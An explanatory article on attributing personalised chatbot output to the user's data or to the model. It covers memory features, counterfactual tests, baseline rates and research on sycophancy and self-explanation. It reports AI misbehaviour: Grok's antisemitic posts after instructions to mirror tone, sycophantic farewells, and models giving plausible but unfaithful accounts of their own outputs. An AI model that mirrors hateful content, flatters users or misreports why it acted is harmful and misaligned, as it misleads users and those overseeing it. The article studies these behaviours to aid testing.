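# How to tell whether personalised AI output comes from the user or from the model

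## What the question asks and where content can come from

Personalised AI output is text, pictures or advice that a generative system produces from input that includes information about the user. For example, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT personalises an answer when it draws on an earlier conversation with the user. Most such answers are unremarkable, but occasionally one is violent or oddly intimate. The system may have picked up something about the user, or it may tend to produce such things for anybody. Deciding which explanation is right, or how much each contributes, is a problem of attribution. The output itself is little help, because nothing in it marks which parts came from the user and which from the model.

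Many people encountered this problem in January 2026 through a social media trend, in which X users typed "Create an image of how I treat you" into ChatGPT and posted the results. Gusain (2026), in *How overworked is your ChatGPT?*, reported for the Indian news site Firstpost that timelines had filled with weary, frantic and even rebellious chatbots, some of them in chains, and called the results "both funny and eerily accurate". Other outlets treated the pictures as evidence about the people who requested them. El Cronista's *Cómo le hablas a ChatGPT*, in Argentina, promised that the prompt would reveal hidden sides of the reader's personality and called the picture a symbolic mirror, though it granted that the picture is a narrative construction. Semana's *Las nuevas imágenes creadas por ChatGPT que están arrasando*, in Colombia, claimed that the picture is not random and that people who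 rely on ChatGPT for emotional support tend to get tender scenes, those who use it for work or study get sober ones, and those who are kind to it get gratitude.

Semana may be partly right, but it relies on interpreting pictures that people chose to post, and people seldom post dull ones. Some features of the pictures plainly did not come from the user. Many show the same small robot with rounded corners and a screen for a face, and at least a few people who ran the prompt with memory off and no personal instructions got that robot too. The wording of the prompt also varied. Semana's version asks ChatGPT to draw how it feels the user has treated it and adds "be honest", and a sad or exhausted robot is an obvious way to draw an honest complaint. Some users did not recognise themselves at all. The Slovak article *Z nevinnej vety pre ChatGPT sa stal hit, ktorý baví ľudí*, on interez.sk, describes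 pictures in which user and chatbot embrace like lovers, and quotes one user who swears he writes nothing strange to it.

Asking the chatbot to explain its output is not much more informative. Carrigan (2026) published on his blog ChatGPT's explanation of the picture it had made for him, which flatteringly described him as friendly to the system but not fooled by it. The same system produced the picture and the explanation, probably from much the same stored information, so the explanation is not an independent check on the picture. He then gave the whole post to Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the rival company Anthropic, with personalisation switched on, and asked whether he related to Claude in a similar way. The reply opened with "You test frameworks rigorously". Opus 4.5 had ChatGPT's description of him in its input, so its apparent agreement is not independent confirmation either.

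So if a user gets a picture of a robot in chains, we can't tell from that picture alone whether it reflects months of rudeness by the user or a prompt that produces robots in chains for a fair share of people, rude or polite.

### How a personalised answer comes about

A language model, the kind of program underneath ChatGPT, takes text and computes what is likely to come next. In products of this kind, information about a particular user reaches the model mainly as text in the input. The software developer Simon Willison explained this in October 2024, when it was popular to ask ChatGPT what it had learned about one's personality. At that time, he wrote, ChatGPT could use the current conversation, a few short notes it might have saved, and whatever the user had typed into the settings. Memory was "just a few extra lines of text" that the product added to the input without showing the user.

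By May 2025, ChatGPT could draw more generally on a user's earlier conversations. Willison compared the result to a dossier that the system applies to every future chat, and he found image generation using his chat history when he had not expected it to. People who joined the January 2026 trend were therefore right that their history could influence their pictures, but this does not show whether it did or what it contributed.

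In outline, an assistant with memory produces an answer like this:

1. The company running the product supplies a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually does not see.
2. The product adds the personality setting, if the user has chosen one. ChatGPT offers styles such as Friendly, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI describes the setting as a guide to style and tone that does not control every kind of content a user may ask for. Somebody who has picked Friendly and asks for computer code gets ordinary working code.
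3. The product adds a user profile, meaning a short summary of the user, and any custom instructions. These are standing directions that the user writes; OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as telling ChatGPT what it should know about the user and how the user prefers it to respond.
4. The product adds memory: notes or passages from earlier conversations that the system has stored. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also names files and connected apps such as Gmail among the things personalisation can draw on.
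5. The conversation so far goes in, with the model's own replies as well as the user's messages.
6. The user's latest request goes in.
7. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Products order the parts differently, and some merge the profile with the memory. Generating a picture from the input takes extra components, but the picture depends on the input in the same general way.

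These parts can also conflict. OpenAI warns that a saved memory of a preference for serious, professional answers may override a playful personality, and that instructions during a conversation can change the personality's effect again. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context is likely to improve the answer. A remark from months ago can therefore affect one answer but not the next, even if the user has changed nothing.

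The last step has a compact mathematical form. Write *x* for the whole joined input, *θ* for the numbers inside the model that training has fixed, and *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ for the fragments of the answer. The probability of a particular answer is then

P(*y* | *x*, *θ*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*, *θ*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁, *θ*) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *θ*)

The input *x* includes the company's system prompt, the system's guesses about the user, and everything the model has already written in the conversation, as well as what the user wrote. The formula therefore does not support treating *x* as the user's share and *θ* as the model's. Each fragment of the answer also becomes part of the input for the next, so an early random draw, such as a character picking up a knife, can push the rest of a story in a direction that neither the user nor the training made especially likely.

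### The possible sources

In an invented example, a user with memory switched on asks a chatbot for a short story each evening. By the fourth week, many of the stories end in a killing. The user has never asked for this, but the memory contains the line "enjoys true-crime podcasts".

Each of the following could have put the killings there. The right-hand column is conjecture about the invented case.

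| Source | What it is | How it could lead to a killing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What the user asks for in words in the present exchange | The user asks only for a short story, which leaves the plot open to every other source |
| Stated preference | A like or dislike the user has expressly told the system | The user once mentioned a love of true crime, and the system kept the remark |
| Inferred preference | A like or dislike the system has guessed from behaviour or history | The user asked about one podcast episode, and the system wrote down a general taste |
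| Company's instructions | The system prompt, and the text behind settings such as personality | The system prompt calls for gripping stories, or for stories that use the user's interests |
| Model's own earlier words | Previous answers, present in the conversation or carried over by memory | One early murder story becomes the pattern for later ones |
| Pretraining data | The large body of text from which the model first learned to predict language | Much published short fiction turns on a death |
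| Later training and rewards | Further rounds in which developers reward some answers over others | The people or programs scoring answers preferred dramatic endings |
| Chance | The random draw at each fragment | A violent turn comes up on a given evening and might not on a second try |

These sources interact. The podcast line can lead to a murder plot only if the model has learned in training to use interests listed in a profile as plot material. A model with a strong habit of murder plots might not produce one until something in the input touches on crime. Tracing content to the user or the model also doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Even a killing that traces back to the podcast line depends on several choices the user never made, including the company's decisions about what the memory records and when the model sees it.

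A single horrible story may be the result of chance, though the person who receives it will naturally look for a reason. The example therefore involves many stories in a week. Random outputs would vary, so a run of similar endings suggests that something in the input or the training makes such endings likely.

### What "the user wanted it" can mean

People who blame the user for a result tend to say that the user wanted it, or that the system gave the user what they like. These statements can mean at least four different things.

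The plainest is that the user requested it. In the invented example this is false, and the conversation log would show as much.

A weaker claim is that the user stated a preference for it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives a harmless example in which someone who once said they like Thai food later asks what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account. The user did state that preference, but in another conversation and without this lunch in mind. Applying it to lunch takes only a small inference. Going from someone's taste in podcasts to what they want in bedtime fiction takes a much larger one, because many people who listen to true crime on the way to work would rather not have a murder in their bedtime story.

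A preference can also be inferred, meaning that the system guessed it and the user never stated it. The system can draw false conclusions from true facts. TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to make an image describing my life* reports on an image that turned the writer's interest in AI and robotics into ownership of a small robot and seemed to show the writer as the family dog. A saved memory does not always show whether the user stated a preference or the system inferred it. OpenAI's help page on saved memories describes them as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, but OpenAI says elsewhere that ChatGPT also saves useful context by itself. An entry such as "Enjoys true-crime podcasts" would read the same in either case.

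The most demanding claim is that the user would endorse the result on reflection, after seeing what the system had been doing and why. This claim can be true when the others are false, or the reverse. The user in the example might read through a month of stories and be surprised to find that the ones with murders were the best, or they might be appalled and ask the system to forget the podcasts. Their behaviour in the meantime is weak evidence either way. A system could count their return each evening as approval, but they may have come back out of habit for a story and put up with the endings.

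Showing that a story matches a user's stated taste does not prove that the user asked for it or would approve of it. People who disagree about whether the user is "the source" are often using "want" in different senses.

### Attribution as a claim about what would have changed

Attributing a feature of an output to a source means claiming that the feature would have been absent, or less likely, if that source had been different and the others had stayed the same. A resemblance between the feature and the source is not enough to show this. A killing in the output fits a user's interest in true crime, and a robot under a heap of paper fits a demanding user, but both might have appeared anyway.

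The claim can be put in the notation already introduced. Let *K* stand for "the story ends in a killing", let *m* be the memory with the podcast line in it and *m*′ the same memory without it, and let *c* be everything else in the input. The contribution of the line is

P(*K* | *m*, *c*, *θ*) − P(*K* | *m*′, *c*, *θ*)

The line matters if the difference is large, but if the difference is near zero, any apparent fit is a coincidence. A claim about the model rests on the same comparison, with *m* fixed and another model's *θ*′ in place of *θ*. Two sources can both show a large difference for the same stories if the killings depend on the two together.

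Two details in this definition cause trouble in practice. First, the result depends on how the source is changed. Removing the podcast line may give a different result from replacing it with "enjoys gardening podcasts". Second, keeping everything else the same can leave out the source's earlier effects. Suppose the user keeps all the stories in one long conversation. By the fourth week, *c* contains three weeks of earlier stories, some of them perhaps violent because of the podcast line. Deleting the line now leaves those stories in place, so the next story may still end in a killing. The small difference would correctly measure what the line contributes tonight but understate its effect since the first evening.

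The definition also separates a pattern from a single case. Repeated runs can test whether the podcast line makes killings more common. It is harder to show that tonight's victim died because of the line. If killings would sometimes have appeared without it, nobody can say for certain that this one would not have, so a claim about a single story should usually be stated as a probability. The same applies to the January pictures, where each user had one picture and wanted to know about that one.

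A product's list of sources does not answer the question either. ChatGPT can show some of the past chats, memories or files that contributed to a response, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped it. Even a complete list would show only that the sources were available to the model, not whether the answer would have been different without them.

### Mirroring, sycophancy and misalignment

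Three words come up whenever people try to say what kind of thing has gone wrong. Writers use all of them loosely.

Mirroring is taking on the user's themes, tone or viewpoint, whether or not this pleases the user. For example, a chatbot is mirroring when it answers slang with slang or puts a detective into a story for a fan of true crime.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating the user where the facts or the situation do not warrant it. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define it as excessively or uncritically validating, amplifying or aligning with what a user asserts, whether that is a fact, a judgement or a feeling. They stress that an answer can be factually accurate and still be sycophantic if it is oriented towards pleasing the user. They also distinguish sycophancy in AI from human flattery, which is deliberate, and trace it to training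 data, training objectives, and design choices that favour agreement over accuracy. On that view, sycophantic output has two sources, because the readiness to agree comes from the model and what it agrees with comes from the user.

Some research papers count mirroring a user's viewpoint as a form of sycophancy, under the name "perspective sycophancy". This broader definition is partly justified, because a system that always reflects a person's outlook can mislead them without complimenting them. But it makes the question "is this mirroring or sycophancy?" impossible to answer. The difference matters for violent stories, since a system could reproduce a theme that the user dislikes.

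A later trend shows how both can appear in one answer. In the autumn of 2026, users began telling ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and posting its farewells. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes replies built from remembered dates, events and small shared habits, including one that counted "roughly 900 instances of the word CHAT" in a user's history. The remembered details are mirroring. The trend revived worries about sycophancy because the replies used those details to make the user's departure sentimental. The user supplied the details and the joke, but the sentiment is more likely to be either a habit of the model or the way it would respond to that joke from almost anyone, though a screenshot cannot show which.

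In writing about AI, "misalignment" can mean any behaviour that the developers did not intend, including sycophancy. A narrower sense is more useful for telling causes apart. It covers only behaviour that serves aims neither the user nor the developer wants and that does not depend on pleasing the user. A system that slipped violence into stories to upset a reader would be misaligned in this sense.

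All three readings fit the invented example. The killings could be mirroring, if the model carries the podcast theme into fiction regardless of how the user reacts. They could be sycophancy, if it writes murders because they seem to win the user's approval. The example supports this reading less than people tend to assume, because Du and colleagues find that AI sycophancy is mostly reactive, appearing once the user has made a view or feeling explicit, and this user has expressed no view about killings. Misalignment would need evidence that the model has an aim, and a month of grim endings does not provide it. Telling the three apart requires tests that vary the user's information and the user's reactions separately. The killings may also be none of the three, since a model trained on a lot of crime fiction may write murders because short stories often contain them, without any aim or regard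 to this user.

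## Recovering what the model was given

To test where content came from, the tester changes one part of the input and runs the request again, so they first need to know what the original input was. In the invented example, that input is the memory, the settings and the conversation as they stood on the evening a particular story was generated. Most people start looking later, when some of this may have changed. OpenAI says that what ChatGPT derives from chat history can change as the system updates what is most useful to remember. A new personality setting in ChatGPT also applies to existing conversations, so the current setting may not be the one used for an old story.

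Investigating can also alter the evidence. If a user asks in an ordinary chat why the model's stories keep ending in murder, the system may save a new memory about murder. It is safer to copy all saved memories and other inputs before asking.

### What a user can inspect

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each let users read at least part of what their assistants remember. The table shows where to look as of late 2026, according to OpenAI's help pages, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*.

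| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored information | Memory summary, or a list of saved memories in the older version; custom instructions; personality | A list of topics, each of which opens to show its text | Memory summary, sorted into categories; information the user asked Gemini to save |
| Signs that an answer used it | "Sources" below the answer | A visible search step, and links to the original chats | "Your saved info" among the sources below the answer |
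| Past conversations | Export as a ZIP file | Export, which includes the memory | Activity page, if the user lets Google keep activity |
| Chat without stored information | Temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Memory paused and chat search switched off | Personal Intelligence switched off before the chat starts |

A summary may be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that the product does not display individually. The model may therefore have received the podcast line even if the summary omits it. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports that Gemini confused the reporter's real interests with experiments he had run on it. Mistaken entries should be saved along with the correct ones, because the model can use either.

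Gemini also keeps a history of when information entered its memory or changed. If that history showed that the podcast line was added after the first killings, the line could not have caused them. However, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the feature officially supports adults in the US with a paid plan, although Android Authority found it working in a browser on a free account elsewhere.

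Signs that an answer used stored information are helpful, but they can be wrong or missing. Google warns that Gemini may occasionally display the "Your saved info" label incorrectly. OpenAI leaves Sources out of conversations shared by link, so recipients cannot see which memories ChatGPT listed for an answer.

The chat export is most useful for finding where a memory came from. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the ZIP file contains the conversations and a searchable viewer. Searching for "podcast" might show whether the user stated a love of true crime or only asked about one episode. The export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link from the settings page lasts 24 hours. The export cannot restore deleted chats. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that a memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted, so deleting chats can make a memory's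 origin impossible to trace.

Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT's temporary chats gained a personalised mode on 27 August 2026, so "temporary" no longer guarantees a chat without memory. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that the user must choose the mode before the first message and cannot change it later. An unsaved temporary chat disappears from the user's view, so a tester should copy the results before closing it. Google says that switching personalisation off halfway through a Gemini chat leaves the earlier part of that chat in the context.

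Anthropic says Claude will not remember incognito chats. This description covers later chats, but not whether Claude can use existing memories during an incognito chat. Pausing memory is clearer, since Anthropic says Claude then neither uses existing memories nor adds new ones. Exame's *ChatGPT, Gemini e Claude agora lembram de você* (2026) reports that users can also turn Claude's memory off for a single conversation before sending the first message.

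OpenAI says that even in an unpersonalised ChatGPT chat, limited safety-related context from earlier conversations may reach the model in rare, high-risk situations. A request for a bedtime story probably wouldn't trigger this, but the user has no way to confirm that.

### What only the company can see

Users normally cannot see all of the input the model was given. The largest hidden piece is the system prompt. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, written for software developers, says this prompt guides tone, level of detail and style. Developers who build their own product write the prompt themselves. ChatGPT users can see that they have chosen "Cynical", but they normally cannot see the wording that makes the model's replies cynical.

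The system's full set of inferences is also hard to recover. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, keeps saved memories separate from inferences drawn from chat history. Microsoft tells users who want to remove the inferences to turn off the whole chat-history setting or contact their administrator. Google (2026) lists chat summaries, "personalized insights" and the model's thinking steps among the data it collects, but the Memory summary shows users a selection of what Gemini remembers, not the exact text the model received at a given time.

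A link to an old chat shows that the system consulted it, but not which passages the model received. If a long chat contains both a remark about podcasts and a complaint about gory films, the link doesn't show whether the model received one or both. The exact model version is often uncertain too, because a company can change the model or the instructions around it without changing the name on the screen.

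A user who cannot get these items can still run useful tests, but the results will apply to the whole product. The user won't be able to tell the model's effects from those of the hidden instructions and other text the company added.

### Asking the model why it wrote something

Asking the chatbot seems like a way to fill these gaps, and the companies partly encourage it. OpenAI tells users they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, and according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026), users can ask Gemini whether it used information from past chats.

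The reply can be good evidence of what was in the input. If a chatbot names a particular podcast that nobody has mentioned in the conversation, it probably got the name from memory. The reply is much weaker evidence of what caused the output. If the user in the invented example asks why tonight's victim died, the chatbot might answer that the user enjoys true crime. As with ChatGPT's explanation of Carrigan's picture, that answer draws on the same stored information as the output. A friend who read the memory and the story would offer the same explanation without knowing how the model works, so the chatbot could give it even if the remembered line had made no difference to the story.

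*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) expresses the problem in two equations. Keep *x* for the input, *θ* for the trained numbers and *y* for the answer, and write *z* for the explanation. Then, in slightly simplified form,

*y* = *f*(*x*, *θ*, *u*₁)

*z* = *g*(*x*, *y*, *θ*, *u*₂)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ stand for hidden influences, such as the model's general tendencies and the random draw. In the second equation, the explanation depends on the input and the finished answer, but it need not depend on whichever part of *x* or *u*₁ produced *y*. A model may therefore choose an answer because of a hidden bias and then explain it by citing something plausible in the prompt.

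The paper's test changes a detail in the prompt, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions that detail. Under the paper's working definition, an explanation is faithful when both happen or neither does. An explanation would fail if it cited the podcasts when removing them left the decision unchanged, or omitted them when removing them changed it.

How well models describe their own behaviour depends heavily on their training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 models on a decision task and checked whether the models' descriptions of themselves matched how they decided. Between two saved copies of a model from different points in training, performance on the decisions improved moderately, to 0.92, while the faithfulness score rose sharply, to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report on itself.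 A model can therefore be fairly good at a task while describing its own behaviour badly. The researchers do not consider even a matching description quite enough, since a model might have learned the right words separately from the behaviour. They propose a further test for that and have tried it on 32 pairs of fine-tuned models as a proof of concept.

There is also evidence that training can improve self-explanation. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained on a fixed set of explanations could track later changes in their own behaviour that those explanations did not cover. This suggests that a model's account of itself can be better than what an outside observer could guess. But the experiments used specially trained models and behaviour that the researchers could measure, so they do not show how accurately a consumer chatbot can explain a stored memory's effect on a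 story.

A leading question, such as "Is it because of my podcasts?", can make the model's explanation even less reliable because it invites a yes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, lists sycophancy among the reasons a model may give a coherent but misleading explanation. The paper also warns against treating a single run as definitive, because models vary between runs. Asking again in several fresh chats may expose contradictions, but agreement proves little if every chat contains the same memory.

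Measuring activity inside the model can provide a separate check. For most users, a chatbot's explanation is best treated as a suggestion about what to test.

### Grok in July 2025

The public seldom learns which hidden instructions lay behind a notorious output. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, is a partial exception. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) reported that Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler in July 2025.

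xAI apologised and published an explanation. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that the company no longer intended to use. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI blamed three passages in particular, which Willison (2025) reproduced:

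- Grok should speak bluntly and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct".
- Grok should take in the "tone, context and language of the post" and match them in its reply.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

When someone on X called on Grok, the model received these instructions together with posts from the thread. If the posts were hateful, the instructions to reflect their tone and to be engaging both favoured a hateful reply, and the line about causing offence removed a reason to hold back. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes xAI as saying that the passages had steered Grok "to ignore its core values in certain circumstances" for the sake of engagement. xAI singled out the instruction about tone. According to The Decoder's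 summary of xAI's account, the bot mirrored posts as a result, even when they were extremist. This was mirroring in the sense defined earlier, and xAI's own instructions had called for it.

xAI says that it identified the passages through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, an engineer removes one part of a system, runs the rest again and checks whether the behaviour changes. Write *s* for the full instructions, *s*′ for the instructions without one passage, *t* for the posts in the thread and *H* for a hateful reply. The effect of the passage is

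P(*H* | *s*, *t*, *θ*) − P(*H* | *s*′, *t*, *θ*)

If xAI's account is accurate, a few sentences of instructions that no user had written changed how Grok responded to users' posts, without any retraining. The posts also mattered, because they supplied the tone that Grok reflected. Someone who received a vile reply could have read the thread, blamed the other posters or Grok's character, and missed the instructions.

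Even reading xAI's published instructions might have misled an outsider. Czopek reports that over the July 4 weekend the company had updated them to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That sentence resembles the first passage xAI later blamed, but the wording differs and it came from a different change. The public account does not separate the effects of the two changes.

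The account is weaker where xAI blamed the instructions rather than the underlying language model. Removing passages cannot rule out the model as a cause, because *θ* is the same on both sides of the subtraction. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler, and another model given the same passages and thread might have answered sharply without praising anyone, or refused to answer. Czopek concludes that Grok's training and the material it aggregates likely played a role along with its instructions, which fits the evidence better than blaming the instructions alone.

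xAI's statement also gives no number of runs and no rate of hateful replies with and without each passage, so outsiders cannot tell whether one passage was enough or the effect needed all three. The threads would provide another check. The instruction about tone explains hateful replies to hateful posts, but it would be a poor explanation for any hateful reply in a thread that contained nothing of the kind.

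### What to save before testing

Anyone who plans to test a surprising output should save the following before changing a setting, deleting a memory or asking the chatbot about the output. Screenshots are enough for most of these items.

| Save | Without it, nobody can conclude that |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, with dates | the user did or did not ask for the content, or that an earlier answer started the pattern |
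| Memories, custom instructions and any history of changes to them | stored information did or did not supply the theme |
| The original chats behind the relevant memories | a preference was stated rather than inferred |
| Personality, other style settings and connected apps | the content appeared despite neutral settings |
| Source labels, search steps and links shown with the answer | the product reported using a particular chat or memory |
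| The model name shown, the app, and the date and time | a later failure to reproduce the output means that it was a fluke |
| The system prompt and retrieved passages, if the company will provide them | the model, as distinct from the company's instructions or the retrieved text, was the source |

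## Measuring what the model does without the user

After saving the original input, the tester can measure the baseline rate of violent stories, which is how often the model writes them when someone makes the same request with no information about the user. In the notation used earlier, this rate is P(*V* | *c*₀, *θ*), where *V* means "the story is violent" and *c*₀ is an input with everything about the user removed. Because *c*₀ still contains the company's system prompt and the wording of the request, the result describes the whole product and one way of asking.

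### Running and grading the test

Each run needs a new chat with memory switched off, so that earlier stories can't influence later ones. Custom instructions and connected apps should be off too. The tester should use exactly the same request each time, fix the number of runs in advance and keep every output, including refusals and dull stories, because someone who stops at the first gruesome story will tend to overestimate the rate.

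The tester should then decide what counts as violent before anyone reads the stories. In the invented example, the rule might be that a character kills or seriously injures someone during the story, which excludes a grandfather who died years before it begins. The grader shouldn't know where each story came from, so the tester can mix the baseline stories with stories from the user's own account, remove names and dates, and shuffle them. A grader who knew that a story came from the account with the podcast line might see menace in an otherwise ordinary locked door. A plot about a podcast host would still give away its source, so the tester can also ask the grader to guess where each story came from. If the guesses are mostly right, the grading was not blind.

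A language model can grade hundreds of stories quickly, but a person should check a sample of its decisions. Changing the grader can also change the rate, so a baseline rate is comparable only with rates produced by the same rule and grader. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it has updated its evaluations. For long conversations about suicide and self-harm, it had split one grader into two.

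### Why ten stories settle little

In this invented example, the grader marks 6 of 100 baseline stories as violent. The observed rate is 6%, but another 100 stories might include three or nine violent ones. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

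The Wilson interval suits small counts. It contains every candidate rate *p* for which the observed rate *p̂* is no more than 1.96 standard errors away:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of stories, and the square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error when the true rate is *p*. With *p̂* = 0.06 and *n* = 100, the condition holds for every *p* from about 2.8% to 12.5%.

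A more familiar shortcut uses *p̂* in place of *p* under the root and gives the same margin on both sides. If all ten stories are harmless, that margin is zero, even though ten stories are too few to show that the model never writes a violent one. Equal margins can also extend below 0% or above 100%. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% (± 7%) of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which puts the top of the range at 101%.

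| Violent stories (invented) | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 43.4% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 27.8% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| 6 of 100 | 6% | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| 24 of 400 | 6% | 4.1% to 8.8% |

If the true rate is 6%, someone who runs the request five times has a 73% chance of seeing no violent story, and someone who runs it ten times still has a 54% chance. Getting only pleasant stories in a few runs therefore shows very little. Getting one murder in five runs would give an estimate of 20%, which is more than three times too high. The interval accounts only for chance, not for a badly chosen grading rule or a change the company made to the model halfway through the test.

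At a 6% baseline, someone who reads a new story every evening would get about two violent ones in 30 days even if no podcast influenced the stories, so a single violent story needs no special explanation. A cluster is harder to explain, because the chance of four or more violent stories in one week is about 1 in 2,500 at 6% and about 1 in 160 at 12.5%, the top of the interval. Both figures assume a separate chat each evening.

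### Sameness across samples and models

A model's strong tendency is easy to mistake for personalisation. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 answers to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 from each of 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The request contained nothing about the user, yet 80.5% of the answers used a river. If a keen kayaker made the same request and got a river, the answer would look tailored, but the model would probably have used a river anyway.

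They were re-examining a larger study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which took 100 open-ended requests from real chats and sampled 50 answers to each from every model, with settings that allow plenty of random variation. The study turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity of pairs of answers, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

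It is less clear what a score of 0.8 means. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that this shows only the scale and is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so the convergence is real but smaller than the raw scores suggest. Time was also a favourable example for finding convergence, because it gave the least varied answers within a single model of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

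Neither study compares the models with people, who also liken time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot with paid volunteers, but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. The evidence therefore can't show that models are more uniform than humans. This gap matters less for attribution, because the kayaker needs to know how often the model mentions rivers when it knows nothing about kayaking, whatever people would have written. Testers should count the particular content that surprised the user rather than rely on a similarity score, because an answer that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief can score above 0.8.

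Image models have stock answers too. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 made three pictures each of "marriage" and "freedom". The marriage pictures repeat wedding rings and hearts, and the freedom pictures repeat open arms or released birds. Other models drew the same words differently. Three pictures are far too few to estimate how often a model repeats an image, but they suggest that a bird in a birdwatcher's picture of freedom is weak evidence of personalisation.

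### Loops in which output becomes input

Some tendencies are too weak to notice in single outputs. Researchers can expose them by repeatedly feeding a model's output back in as the next input, so that small biases add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that each round turns 1% of lighthouse pictures into something else and 3% of all other pictures into lighthouses. One round changes hardly anything, but over many rounds the share of lighthouses settles at three quarters, where equal numbers of pictures change in each direction.

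*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes an experiment in which one model drew a picture from a text, another described the picture, the first drew the new description, and so on for 100 rounds. The researchers ran 700 of these loops, using 100 varied opening texts at seven levels of randomness. One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military action, passed through people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. The final pictures fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors, which the researchers call "visual elevator music".

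The number 12 deserves some caution because the same clustering method found between 14 and 20 groups when the researchers analysed each level of randomness separately, and some groups are broad, such as domestic scenes and food. The general result is more reliable. Hintze and colleagues repeated the test with 16 pairings of four image generators and four describing models, and the loops again ended in clusters of similar pictures. Convergence can also be quick. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), successive pictures in a similar loop were much alike from the second round onward in most cases.

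For stories, the closest experiment is a version of the telephone game, in which each player passes on what the last one whispered. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave a model a text written by a person, passed the result to a fresh copy of the model, and continued for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For properties such as length and positivity, they fitted a straight line relating the end of the chain to its start:

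*x*(end) = *I* + *s* × *x*(start)

If *s* is between −1 and 1, running one chain after another would bring the property, whatever its starting value, towards *I*/(1 − *s*), which the researchers call an attractor. The pull is strong when *s* is near zero, because the starting text then has almost no effect on the result. The attractor is extrapolated from the fitted line, but when the researchers estimated it from only the first ten steps, it matched the later steps reasonably well.

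The pull was strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration" and weakest for "rephrase". The less the instruction specified, the more the model's own habits decided the outcome, and "write me a short story" specifies very little. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language as a classifier scores it, fell quickly towards zero, so these chains did not uncover a hidden tendency towards rudeness. However, the models are now old, and a politely worded story about a murder could still score near zero for toxicity.

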